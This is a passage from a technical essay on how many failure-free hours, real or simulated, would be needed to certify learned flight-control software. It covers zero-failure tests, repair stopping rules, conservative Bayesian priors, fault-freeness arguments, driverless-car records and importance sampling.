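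If the test allows one failure, the chance of passing becomes the chance of no failures plus the chance of exactly one, which is

$$e^{-rt}(1+rt)$$

If one failure is allowed, software that fails at exactly the limit, *r* per hour, has a 5 percent chance of passing a test of 4.74/*r* hours. The reliability handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, lists the factors to use in place of 4.74 for up to 20 allowed failures. The tester has to choose the number of allowed failures in advance. If a tester plans for none but extends the test to the one-failure length after a first failure, and to the two-failure length after a second, software exactly at the limit would pass about 9 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

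Showing that the software matches the human failure rate would take about six months of failure-free flying by all the large commercial jets in Boeing's count, and showing a rate ten times lower would take five years. The billion-hour claim would take 38 years, or about one and a half times all the hours those jets have flown since 1959. If all of them had carried the same system since then and it had never failed, their record would support the claim with only 86 percent confidence.

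At least one industrial standard nevertheless includes such numbers. An annex to IEC 61508, which covers safety electronics in factories and other plants, lists 3 billion failure-free hours for the standard's most demanding level (Daniels and Tudor, 2022, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*). Aviation's DO-178C has no such numbers. It also gives no guidance on models that predict reliability from measurements of the development process, because the available ones did not inspire confidence.

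### Butler and Finelli's argument

Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded that nobody could measure the reliability of life-critical software by testing it. Their argument assumes that testers supply inputs and check outputs without looking inside the program, so it applies directly to trained networks, which testers can't usefully read.

They required a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or one failure in ten billion hours, which is ten times stricter than the last row of the table above. They then calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure with different numbers of copies running at once. The next table shows their results, with two rows added for faster testing.

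| Copies running in real time | Average wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |
| 13,900 (equivalent to Centaur's training pace) | 82 years |
| 1.39 million (100 times Centaur's pace) | 10 months |

Demonstrating the rate with 95 percent confidence would take three times as long as each of these waits. Testing with ten copies would plainly take too long to be practical, and Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more, because each copy was an expensive fault-tolerant computer system.

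They also considered running the tests faster than real time. If a test of one input takes time *R*, and a failure turns up once in every 1/*p* inputs, then the average wait for a failure is *R*/*p*. For a flight of *t* hours with an allowed failure probability *P*, this becomes

$$D=\frac{RKt}{P}$$

The product *RK* is the testing time needed for each hour of flight. If a computer takes a tenth of a second to test an input and the software reads ten inputs a second, *RK* is 1, so each hour of flight takes an hour to test. At the same computing speed, testing would take about 32 years for software that reads one input an hour and 16 days for software that reads one a month. Software that reads inputs very infrequently can therefore be tested even to extreme standards.

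Butler and Finelli gave three reasons why this does not help with flight control. Testers cannot reduce *K*, because an aircraft needs commands many times a second. Designers of real-time systems tend to use all the computing power they have, so slower systems usually do more work per input, and *R* rises as *K* falls. Testers must also decide whether each output was right, which can take longer than producing it.

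### Parallel simulation

All three reasons were sound in 1993, but they are much weaker for software that runs in a desktop simulator. *K* is still fixed, but a modern data centre can make *R* very small. The processor in an aircraft has to be approved for flight and is often modest, while the test computers can be the fastest on the market. A compact network computes a command in a tiny fraction of a second. Judging the result is also easier when each test is a whole flight, because a simulator tracks the aircraft's position and can automatically record that it hit the ground.

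The biggest change is that testers can now run thousands of copies at once, because a simulated aircraft needs only computing time. ZME Science reported that Centaur flew a million hours in 72 hours. That pace is equal to about 13,900 copies flying in real time, more than in the largest test that Butler and Finelli tabulated. In 24 hours it would produce a third of a million flight hours, or 38 years of nonstop flying, which is consistent with Helsing's own claim of "decades of virtual air combat experience in as little as 24 hours".

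At that pace, the 40 million hours needed to demonstrate the human rate would take about 120 days. Demonstrating a rate ten times lower would take a little over three years, and supporting the billion-hour claim would take about 25 years. Ten times as much computing would cut these times to 12 days, four months and two and a half years.

Centaur's figure is for training, so it's only a rough guide to the speed of testing. Testing doesn't require the computation used to adjust the network's weights. But a simulator accurate enough for approval may run far more slowly than one built for training, particularly if it has to generate camera images for the software to interpret. If *R* were a hundred times larger, the 120 days would become 33 years on the same computers.

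Only desktop simulation can also be accelerated, because hardware-in-the-loop rigs run in real time. A thousand rigs running day and night would need four and a half years to accumulate 40 million hours and about 340 years to accumulate 3 billion. Real flight hours would accumulate even more slowly, because each flight needs an aircraft.

Butler and Finelli's conclusion therefore still holds for tests on real hardware. Desktop simulation can now supply enough hours to test for the human accident rate, and with a large enough budget it could reach even the billion-hour limit. For simulation, their conclusion now depends on whether simulated hours satisfy the conditions behind the 3/*r* rule.

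### Conditions that computing does not change

Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, insists that a log of failure-free hours is not enough and that developers must also show that the conditions hold. Daniels and Tudor argue that the conditions rarely hold for software. They give examples, some of which testers can deal with in a simulator.

The failure rate is not constant during a flight, since landing is far more dangerous per hour than cruise. Testers can avoid this problem by counting flights instead of hours. To show that software causes no more than one fatal accident in 5.6 million flights, they would need about 17 million flights without one. At the average length of a jet flight, that is the same 40 million hours, but the calculation no longer requires every hour to be equally risky.

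Memory that persists between runs is harder to deal with. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs. Once the counter reaches its maximum of 65,535, the next run resets it to zero and produces a wrong output. A tester who stopped just before that would have seen no failures. In 2015 the FAA warned of a similar fault in a real aircraft, the Boeing 787. After 248 days of continuous power, a software counter in the generator controls would overflow, and the aircraft could lose all its AC electrical power.

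This is the weakness of adding up hours from many copies. NIST treats ten machines running for 100 hours each as equal to one running for 1,000 hours, which is correct if the failure rate is constant. Daniels and Tudor object that a million copies running for an hour each provide no evidence about the second hour. A million simulated flights that all begin with a freshly started computer would never reveal the 787's fault. Testers can run some copies through months of consecutive flights, or start them with counters already near their limits, but only if they know which parts of the software carry information from one flight to the next. A network with fixed weights may carry none, but the ordinary code around it often carries some.

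The test must also match the operational profile. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then failed on 29 February 2020. Simulation is better than experience here because the tester can draw each flight's date at random. Among 17 million flights simulated this way, more than 11,000 would fall on 29 February.

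That works only for conditions someone thought to vary. Ladkin describes software whose developers had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. A simulator built on the developers' beliefs would have given every flight a good GPS signal, and no number of extra hours would have exposed the problem. Profiles also go out of date. IATA's figures show 67 percent more reported jamming events in 2025 than in 2023, and reports of false GPS signals almost tripled.

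Ladkin sometimes applies this condition more strictly than statistics requires. A random sample only has to come from the same distribution as the future flights, not contain them. Discussing operating systems, Ladkin suggests treating everything from start-up to shut-down as one input, and then doubts that future use could ever match the record, since no two such sequences are alike. This doubt is more justified for old service records, which nobody sampled at random, than for simulated flights, which testers can draw at random from a declared profile.

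The remaining condition is that testers notice every failure. If their checks catch only half, 3/*r* hours without a detected failure rule out a rate of 2*r* instead of *r*. In practice, the checks are likely to miss particular kinds of failure. A simulator records a crash, but it may not be programmed to record a flight at the wrong altitude through airspace that happened to be empty. Longer testing won't reveal a kind of failure that the checks can't detect.

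### The maker's risk

A zero-failure test limits the regulator's risk, which is the risk of approving software that is worse than the target. It gives much less protection to a manufacturer whose software is good. During a test of 3/*r* hours, software exactly twice as good as the target will fail 1.5 times on average, so its chance of passing is

$$e^{-3/2}\approx 0.22$$

Software with a tenth of the target failure rate passes 74 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, software needs a failure rate about 1/58 of the target. A company trying to show that its software matches human pilots will therefore probably fail unless the software is much safer than they are.

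NIST points out that a longer test that allows some failures is fairer. By its factors, a test that allows ten failures takes 17/*r* hours, or 225 million hours for the human rate. That is nearly six times as long as the failure-free test, but software with half the target failure rate passes 77 percent of the time instead of 22 percent.

Butler and Finelli give an example of a test that limits both the risk of accepting bad software and the risk of rejecting good software. Software passes if it fails no more than twice in 8.2 billion hours. Software with a rate of one failure per billion hours would pass about 1 percent of the time, and software ten times better would be rejected 5 percent of the time. Applying the same design to the human rate takes about 110 million hours. That is a more realistic planning figure than 40 million, though it assumes that the software is ten times safer than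 today's flying.

Regulators may not agree to a test that allows some failures. Each failure would be a simulated fatal crash, and a regulator who has seen one will probably want the manufacturer to fix its cause before the software carries passengers. Only failure-free tests would then count, and many manufacturers with good software would fail, make a repair and ask to try again.

### Testing again after a repair

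*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) studies this situation for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The electricity company offered to show, with 99 percent confidence, that the software would fail in fewer than one emergency in 1,000. That takes about 4,600 simulated emergencies without a failure. If the software failed during the test, one proposal was to repair it and repeat the whole test, without counting earlier successes.

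Littlewood and Wright found that restarting the test from zero after a failure can be too lenient, because it ignores that an early failure suggests the software is poor. Their alternative counts the hours run before a failure but raises the total required after each one. For continuously running software with a limit of one failure in 1,000 hours, the required total is 4,605 hours with no failures, 6,638 with one and 8,406 with two. Software that fails after 1,000 hours must therefore run another 5,638 without failing again, while software that fails after 4,000 needs only 2,638 more. Restarting from zero would require another 4,605 hours in either case.

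For the human accident rate at 95 percent confidence, the totals are 40, 63 and 84 million hours, as in the first table. A crash after 10 million hours would require another 53 million. A crash after 35 million would require another 28 million, which is fewer hours than the original test. Extending a test in this way is what raised the chance of passing borderline software from 5 to 9 percent. Littlewood and Wright avoid this problem by treating all failure rates as equally likely at the start, then calculating how probable each one is given the results.

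They prefer a stricter rule based on prediction. After *j* failures in *t* hours, their model gives the chance of no failures in the next *t*₀ hours as

$$\left(\frac{t}{t+t_0}\right)^{j+1}$$

After 40 million failure-free hours, the chance of getting through the next 40 million without a failure is therefore only one half. A manufacturer who hears "95 percent confidence" may expect much better odds. If the regulator sets the prediction target so that a failure-free test still takes 40 million hours, the total rises to about 81 million hours with one failure and 121 million with two. Under this rule, the failure-free run required after a failure is longer than the original 40 million hours, however late the failure came.

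Both rules assume that the repair leaves the failure rate unchanged. This is conservative if the repair works, because the true failure rate is then lower than assumed. But Littlewood and Wright admit that their model does not allow for a repair that makes the software much worse.

This gap matters more for learned flight software than for ordinary code. After repairing a conventional program, a programmer can often point to the few lines that changed and argue that the rest behaves as before. Daniels and Tudor would count earlier test hours only if someone can justify doing so, and would otherwise restart the test. Counting them is hard to justify for a network, because retraining can change every weight, and changing a single weight was enough to spoil the small altitude-holding network. The safe course is to treat a retrained network as new software with no test hours.

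Restarting from zero brings back the problem of repeated attempts. Software exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing each time, so after 14 attempts it's more likely than not to have passed at least once. Nobody could make 14 attempts when a test took years. With a hundred times Centaur's computing power, 40 million simulated hours would take 29 hours, and a company could make several attempts a week.

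A simple statistical remedy is to divide the 5 percent among the attempts. The regulator could allow a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly passing on the first attempt and 1.25 percent on the second, halving the allowance each time after that. The total stays below 5 percent however many attempts the company makes. For the human rate, the first three attempts would require 49, 58 and 67 million failure-free hours. This also covers a bad repair, because every version has to pass its own full test.

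The remedy works only if the regulator knows about every attempt and each one uses new flights. If a developer trains the software on the flights it failed and then repeats them, the software will do better on those flights, but they are now training hours rather than test hours. Companies can run any number of private trials, provided the official test uses flights that nobody has used to train the software or choose between versions. A regulator could ensure this by choosing the random numbers that determine the simulator's weather, traffic and faults, and keeping them secret until the company has submitted its final version.

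Frequent updates would still be a problem. At Centaur's pace, a first attempt of 49 million hours takes nearly five months, so a manufacturer that released a new version every month would replace each version before finishing the test.

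## Can earlier evidence and service experience reduce the hours?

The calculation that gives 40 million hours to match the human accident rate leaves out what an assessor already knows about the software, so an experienced manufacturer would need as many hours as a company that had never built an aircraft system. Bayesian statistics lets the assessor count earlier evidence. The assessor starts with a prior, which is the probability assigned to each possible failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. A favourable prior shortens the test whether or not it is correct, so the assessor has to justify it.

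### Starting from near-ignorance

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a failure-free test shows if the assessor starts with almost no earlier evidence. Suppose every failure rate *λ* seems equally likely at first. Software with rate *λ* has a chance of *e*<sup>−*λt*</sup> of getting through *t* hours without a failure. After such a test, the probability density of *λ* is therefore

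$$t\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

and the chance of getting through another *s* hours is

$$\int_0^\infty t\,e^{-\lambda t}\,e^{-\lambda s}\,d\lambda=\frac{t}{t+s}$$

After a failure-free test, the chance of another failure-free period of the same length (*s* = *t*) is only one half. The same prior leads to the 3/*r* rule, because the probability that the failure rate is below *r* is 1 − *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>, which reaches 95 percent when *t* is about 3/*r* hours.

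An assessor who starts this way needs a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of a billion more, and 19 billion hours to have a 95 percent chance. A plausible lifetime total for a successful airliner type is 100 million hours. After the 3,000 or so flight-test hours of a new airliner, the assessor would give its software about one chance in 33,000 of running that long without a failure. Airliner software has done far better than this calculation predicts, so authorities evidently have good reasons for confidence other than flight tests.

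Flight tests add very little to confidence that the software fails only once in a billion hours. Software that fails once in a million hours has a 99.7 percent chance of flying 3,000 hours without a failure, and software that fails once in a billion hours is almost certain to do so. Completing those hours without a failure therefore raises the odds in favor of the billion-hour figure by only 0.3 percent. Anyone who is confident of that figure after the tests must have been almost as confident before them.

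### Repair trends and independent versions

Engineers have long hoped to gain the missing confidence by tracking how failures decline during development. Reliability-growth models fit a curve to the times between failures as programmers repair a program, then extend the curve to predict how reliable the program will become. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who ran a program until it failed, repaired the fault and ran it again. The program failed on 98 percent of inputs at first and on 0.08 percent after five repairs. On the fitted curve, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value.

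Their target of one failure in ten billion hours allowed about three failures in a million billion inputs. On the curve, the program would reach that rate after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of running in real time. At the pace of Centaur's training, finding it would take 24 years, or three months with a hundred times as much computing. The extrapolation is a more serious problem, because the curve is fitted to six points and then extended to failure rates more than a hundred billion times lower than any Nagel and Skrivan observed.

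Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) reach a similar view of driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They think the trend in how often human drivers take over is useful for planning but unsuitable for safety claims. Such trends are even less suitable for neural networks, because retraining can introduce new faults while it removes old ones.

Another old idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If the versions failed as independently as separate computers do, engineers could multiply their failure rates in the same way. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether versions do fail independently, using 27 versions of a missile-defence program written by students at two universities. In a million tests, two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times. They failed together far more often than independent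 versions would have, because the teams had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

Even a small overlap in the failures of two software versions makes them much more likely to fail together. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and one in a thousand of its failures also affects the other. The pair then fails together once in 100 million hours, a hundred times as often as if the failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add that showing independence at such low rates would take as much testing as measuring the whole system. Separate versions can still catch many errors, but multiplying their failure rates doesn't give a reliable failure rate for the pair.

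Networks trained on the same data or in the same simulator are likely to share its gaps. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that images altered to fool one network often fooled others, including some trained on different examples.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

No assessor can honestly assign a probability to every possible failure rate, as a full prior requires. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs that evidence can support, then calculates the result from the worst prior consistent with them. If those beliefs are right, the true answer is no worse than the calculated one, whatever the assessor's full prior would have been.

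Zhao and colleagues use a belief of the form "I am 90 percent confident that the software meets its engineering goal". Call the goal *ε*, the confidence *θ* and the failure rate to be demonstrated *r*. After a failure-free test, the worst prior puts all of *θ* exactly at the goal and all the remaining doubt just above *r*, where bad software is hardest to detect. The assessor's confidence that the rate is no higher than *r* is then at least

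$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon t}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon t}+(1-\theta)e^{-rt}}$$

Setting this to 95 percent gives the required hours:

$$t=\frac{\ln 19-\ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}}{r-\varepsilon}$$

The next table applies this formula to aviation, with an engineering goal a hundred times better than the claim in each case.

| Confidence in the goal before the test | Hours to match the human fatal-accident rate | Hours for less than one failure in a billion hours |
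|---|---|---|
| 20% | 58 million | 4.4 billion |
| 50% | 39 million | 3 billion |
| 80% | 21 million | 1.6 billion |
| 90% | 10 million | 750 million |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

An assessor who is 50 percent confident before testing needs about as many hours as the 3/*r* rule requires. One who is 90 percent confident needs only a quarter as many, and one who is 95 percent confident needs none, because 95 percent is the required confidence.

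To save 30 million hours of testing, the assessor must already be 90 percent sure that the software meets the hardest standard in civil aviation. A goal a hundred times better than the human accident rate is one fatal failure in 1.3 billion hours, which is stricter than the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. If the goal is only twice as good as the human rate, the test takes 20 million hours instead of 10 million with the same 90 percent prior confidence, and 78 million with 50 percent. No amount of failure-free testing can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor's prior beliefs give no reason to expect anything better.

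A crash during the test also increases the required hours more for an assessor with a strong belief. Suppose the assessor also assumes that no software can have a fatal failure rate below one in a trillion hours. After one crash, the worst prior puts the good software at that limit, where it would have been about 75,000 times less likely to crash than software just worse than human pilots. The required total then rises from 10 million hours to about 160 million, compared with 63 million under the ordinary one-failure test. The result is sensitive to the trillion-hour figure, which nobody can measure.

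As evidence for *θ*, Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at similar systems that passed similar checks and finding what fraction turned out to be free of safety faults after long service. They would also count failure-free simulated operation. Simulated hours could then raise the assessor's confidence before real flying begins, but they wouldn't replace real hours one for one. The assessor also can't count the same simulated flights again as test hours.

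### Carrying evidence over to a new version

The same method can help with frequent software updates, which would otherwise reset the count to zero. Zhao and colleagues consider a driverless car that has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough under their assumptions to show with 95 percent confidence that it matches human drivers. If the company then updates the software and the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, no further testing is needed. If the assessor is 99 percent certain, the new version needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80 percent it needs about 170 million.

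At 80 percent, the new version needs more testing than the old one did, because the calculation uses the assessor's confidence that the old version met its engineering goal but assumes only that the new version is probably no worse. An assessor with separate evidence about the new version could start the calculation afresh and might need fewer miles.

In the aviation example, the old version would need 10 million hours. An assessor who was 99 percent sure that an update was no worse would require almost 3 million more. At Centaur's pace, those would take about nine days, so monthly releases would be possible. For a retrained network, however, it is hard to see what besides a long test would make an assessor 99 percent sure.

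Changes in operating conditions are easier to assess if the software stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a driverless car that has driven through the winter and will now drive through the summer in the same city. In the example, difficult situations are assumed to fall from 14 percent of driving to 9 percent, and the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous. On those assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. Current practice, according to the paper, tends to count earlier evidence in full or discard it, and both are hard to defend here. Extra winter driving helps less and less, because it can't remove the 10 percent chance that summer is more dangerous. An airline moving learned flight software from long runways in dry regions to short ones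 in wet regions could not start from the belief that the new conditions were no more dangerous.

### Possible fault-freeness and stepwise entry into service

Authorities let a new airliner carry passengers after about a thousand test flights, far too few to predict decades of service. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) explain this by arguing that the checks required by DO-178C, which yield no failure rate, provide confidence that the software has no faults of kinds that could cause a failure of the severity in question.

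Let *p* be the probability that the software is fault-free, and *q* the chance per flight that it fails if it does contain a fault. Its chance of completing *n* flights without a failure is

$$p+(1-p)(1-q)^n$$

Only the second term shrinks as flights accumulate. If an assessor is 90 percent confident that the software is fault-free, the chance of a failure-free service life is at least 90 percent, however long that life is. Confidence in a low failure rate doesn't give the same assurance, because any rate above zero makes a failure likely over enough flights.

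A one in ten chance of a fatal software fault somewhere in an airliner's lifetime is still unacceptable, so authorities also need some protection in case the software does contain a fault. The test flights provide that protection for a short period. If authorities are 90 percent confident that the software is fault-free and it then completes 1,000 test flights without a failure, even the worst possible value of *q* leaves at least a 97 percent chance that the next 1,000 flights will be free of failures, and at least a 93 percent chance for the next 10,000. For 62 million flights, the number the Airbus A320 family had made by 2014, the chance falls to its minimum of 90 percent. The near-ignorant assessor of 1993 would have put the chance for the next 10,000 flights after testing at 9 percent.

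Rushby and colleagues conclude that when authorities approve an aircraft type, they need a prediction for perhaps its first six months, when only a few aircraft are in service, rather than for its whole life. If those months pass without a failure, the record supports a forecast for the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on. If the record started at 1,000 test flights and each step added ten times the existing total, five steps would take it past 160 million flights. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes recent work by Bishop and colleagues that turns this idea into staged release policies for driverless cars.

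The argument explains current practice well, but nobody has established the value of *p*. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certification experts how many of 100 systems that met a given set of objectives would ever fail because of a fault those objectives should have caught. They also suggested checking service records. They acknowledge that both approaches have weaknesses. An expert who has seen few failures can't easily tell 99 percent from 99.9 percent.

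Stepwise entry also works only if the first serious failure stops the expansion. The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with conventional software that could repeatedly push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. The software met its specification, but the specification was dangerous. After the first crash, in October 2018, airlines kept flying the aircraft and took delivery of more. A second crash followed less than five months later. The two crashes killed 346 people.

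### Whether a learned network can be fault-free

People can come to believe that a conventional program is free of faults by reviewing its requirements and reading its code. A network has no comparable readable code, and its developers often know that it contains errors because it gets some held-out examples wrong.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, doubt that perfection is a realistic goal for networks that classify inputs such as images. A perfectly robust network would have to give the right answer for every small disturbance of every input, which they say is very rarely achievable. They instead estimate how often the network will misclassify an input drawn at random from real operation. To do this, they divide the range of inputs into small regions, estimate the error rate in each and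 weight it by how often inputs from that region occur in service. This could give an assessor a better-founded prior for a network, but it doesn't give the probability that the network has no faults.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) takes the same position on driverless cars. Because such cars have already been involved in fatal failures, it assumes a failure rate above zero and aims for a system that is "safe enough". A low enough failure rate can be nearly as good as having no faults. At one fatal failure in 1.3 billion hours, software would have about a 90 percent chance of running for 150 million hours without one. That is roughly the total for the A320 family's 62 million flights at the average flight length. An assessor who was 90 percent confident of that rate could then claim an 81 percent chance of a failure-free service life.

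Rushby and colleagues count only faults that could cause a failure of the severity in question. A network that suggests cruising altitudes can make mistakes and still contain no catastrophic fault, because the pilot decides which altitude to fly. It might also be possible to prove mathematically that a very small network with few inputs never gives a particular dangerous command. But nobody has a comparable argument for a large network with direct control of an airliner, and level A networks have no track record from which to estimate *p*. If the assessor's confidence is 50 percent instead of 90, the worst-case chance of getting through the first 10,000 passenger flights falls from 93 percent to about 60.

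*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) therefore proposes pairing the learned part with conventional safety subsystems that engineers can verify thoroughly and that can prevent accidents on their own. A strong prior belief that the whole system is free of catastrophic faults would then depend mainly on the conventional part.

### "Proven in use" claims

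Several industrial standards let developers use a good service record as evidence for existing software, an argument known as "proven in use". Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, think such claims usually fail, even when the record seems long enough. In a typical case they describe, a client wants to use an operating system in a safety system that may fail at most once in ten million hours. The client has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure, more than three times the 30 million hours that the 3/*r* rule requires.

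One of their examples is software that stops doing its critical job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The service logs may contain no such inputs, because nobody thought of maintenance as part of normal use. If the new application occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail repeatedly despite its excellent record. Another example is the Linux operating system. According to an account they cite, Linux leaves part of its memory uncleared when it starts, to help generate random numbers, so one run can affect the next.

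A change in operating conditions can cause software that worked before to fail. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked reliably, but the new rocket gained horizontal speed faster, and one number grew too large for the space the program had allotted to it.

The logs also need enough detail to distinguish types of failure. Salako and Muhammad consider a driverless car's monitor, which decides whether to let a planned manoeuvre go ahead. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. They show that logs recording both simply as "failure" can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them conservatively. Interventions are also hard to classify, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Deciding whether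 it was requires a model of what would have happened without braking.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) uses service data to update the safety assessment of an aircraft that taxis with learned perception. One measurement is how often a safety function fails to disconnect the perception software when it should. In one example, no more than two failures in at least ten taxi operations would validate the function's performance. This is a sensible way to catch a wrong assumption early, but on its own it is weak evidence of reliability, because a function that worked only half the time would pass a ten-operation test about 5 percent of the time.

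### What driverless cars have accumulated

Road vehicles are the nearest case in which learned software has a long service record without a human at the controls. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research institute RAND, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock estimated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, and showing with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars match this rate would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing a 20 percent improvement, if some deaths occurred during the test, would take about 5 billion miles.

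Zhao and colleagues recalculated the 275 million miles using conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor who was 90 percent confident beforehand that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles, while one who was 10 percent confident would need 476 million. If 43 deaths occurred during testing, the first assessor would need 79 billion miles to support a claim of 20 percent improvement, about 16 times RAND's figure for the same claim.

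Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the RAND study. It reports 0.01 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58, or 95 percent fewer. Crashes with any reported injury were 82 percent less frequent.

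The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, checked an earlier part of the record, about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The researchers had to remove duplicate reports and decide which minor incidents a human driver would have reported to the police. Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, but other companies don't, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

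This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure people less often than human drivers do where Waymo operates. It does not complete the RAND study's test, which considered only deaths and assumed that the software stays the same, because Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries and updated its software during that period. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three fatal crashes over the same distance, too few for a precise comparison. Waymo's human benchmark also excludes freeways, and the cities where it operates have little snow.

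The crash comparison uses only real miles, although Zhao and colleagues reported that by 2020 Waymo had driven over 10 billion miles in simulation, 36 times the RAND distance, and more than 20 million on roads. Before release, Waymo decides whether a new version is safe enough by using a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by tests and other evidence. It uses the crash record only afterwards, to check the process.

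### Why aviation cannot copy the method

Waymo could show a difference quickly because human drivers injure people often. They have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so fewer than a million miles without one would show that software was at least as good. Airlines have only 56 accidents of all kinds per 100 million flight hours, so the equivalent test would take 5.4 million accident-free hours, or a year of flying by 1,800 airliners at 3,000 hours each. Most of those accidents are not fatal, and a test for fatal accidents would take about 13,000 airliners flying at the same rate for a year.

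Early failures would also do far more harm in airliners than in cars. Waymo began public driverless service in one city and added others over several years. A car that can't handle a situation can usually stop, but an airliner has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, and a single mistake can kill everyone on board. Aviation can start with cargo flights or small aircraft, but their service record would come from different operating conditions than those of a large passenger jet.

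The "shadow operations" in EASA's latest concept paper could produce real hours with much less risk. Learned flight software would receive the sensor data and calculate commands while the crew flew the aircraft. If it ran on all the world's large jets, it would log the required 40 million hours within months. These hours would be good evidence about perception, such as whether the software finds the runway, because its output wouldn't affect what the cameras record next. They would be much weaker evidence about control, because the crew's commands would determine where the aircraft goes and the software would never have to recover from its own mistakes.

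## Can a targeted search for failures replace random simulated flights?

Most flights in a random simulated test are uneventful, so testers learn very little from each one about how the software crashes. Suppose learned flight software causes a fatal accident on one flight in ten million, a little over half the recent airline rate. A failure-free test can show that the rate is below some limit. But a developer who wants to compare two versions, or add up the risks of several failure conditions, needs an estimate of the rate itself. In *N* random flights with failure probability *p*, testers expect *Np* failures, and chance moves that number up or down by about its square root. The relative error is therefore

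$$\frac{\sqrt{Np}}{Np}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

Estimating the failure rate with an error of 10 percent requires observing 100 failures, which would take a billion flights. At the average length of a jet flight and the pace of Centaur's training, simulating them would take more than 19 years.

Rare-event estimation can give the same precision with far fewer runs. Testers simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur, then correct the result.

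### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, testers draw dangerous conditions more often than the operational profile does and give each resulting failure a smaller weight. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of conditions *x* in service and *q*(*x*) their probability in the test. The estimate from *N* flights is

$$\hat{\mu}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,f(x_i)$$

where *f* is 1 if the flight ends in a failure and 0 if it doesn't.

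In the earlier crosswind example, putting strong crosswinds into half the test landings made the landing program's failure rate look 250 times too high, at one in 200. Importance sampling corrects for this by counting each of those failures as 1/250 of a failure, which gives the true rate of one in 50,000. Estimating that rate with an error of 10 percent takes about 20,000 landings with the weighted test, compared with 5 million with random testing.

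The best possible *q* would produce only failures, in proportion to their probability in service, but to construct it testers would already have to know all the failures. Algorithms approach it by simulating a batch of flights, finding which came closest to failing, shifting the sampling towards those conditions and repeating.

Whole flights are harder to handle than single conditions because gusts and sensor errors change at every step. The weight of a flight is the product of the ratios for all its steps. If each step raises the mean square of the weights by 10 percent, 200 steps multiply it by about 190 million, and a few flights with enormous weights dominate the estimate.

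*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) reduced this problem by training neural networks to choose each disturbance based on the aircraft's current state. One test used a model of the system that keeps an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground. The aircraft starts at 578 feet with its nose 27 degrees down and its wings banked 22 degrees, and the system has to level the wings before pulling up. The networks learned to delay the pull-up by increasing the error in the measured roll angle just before it. With 50,000 runs per estimate, the estimated failure probability was off by an average of 9 percent, compared with 74 percent for random sampling. But the system failed about once in 15,000 runs, so this test doesn't show that the method would work for failures hundreds of times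 rarer.

### Splitting

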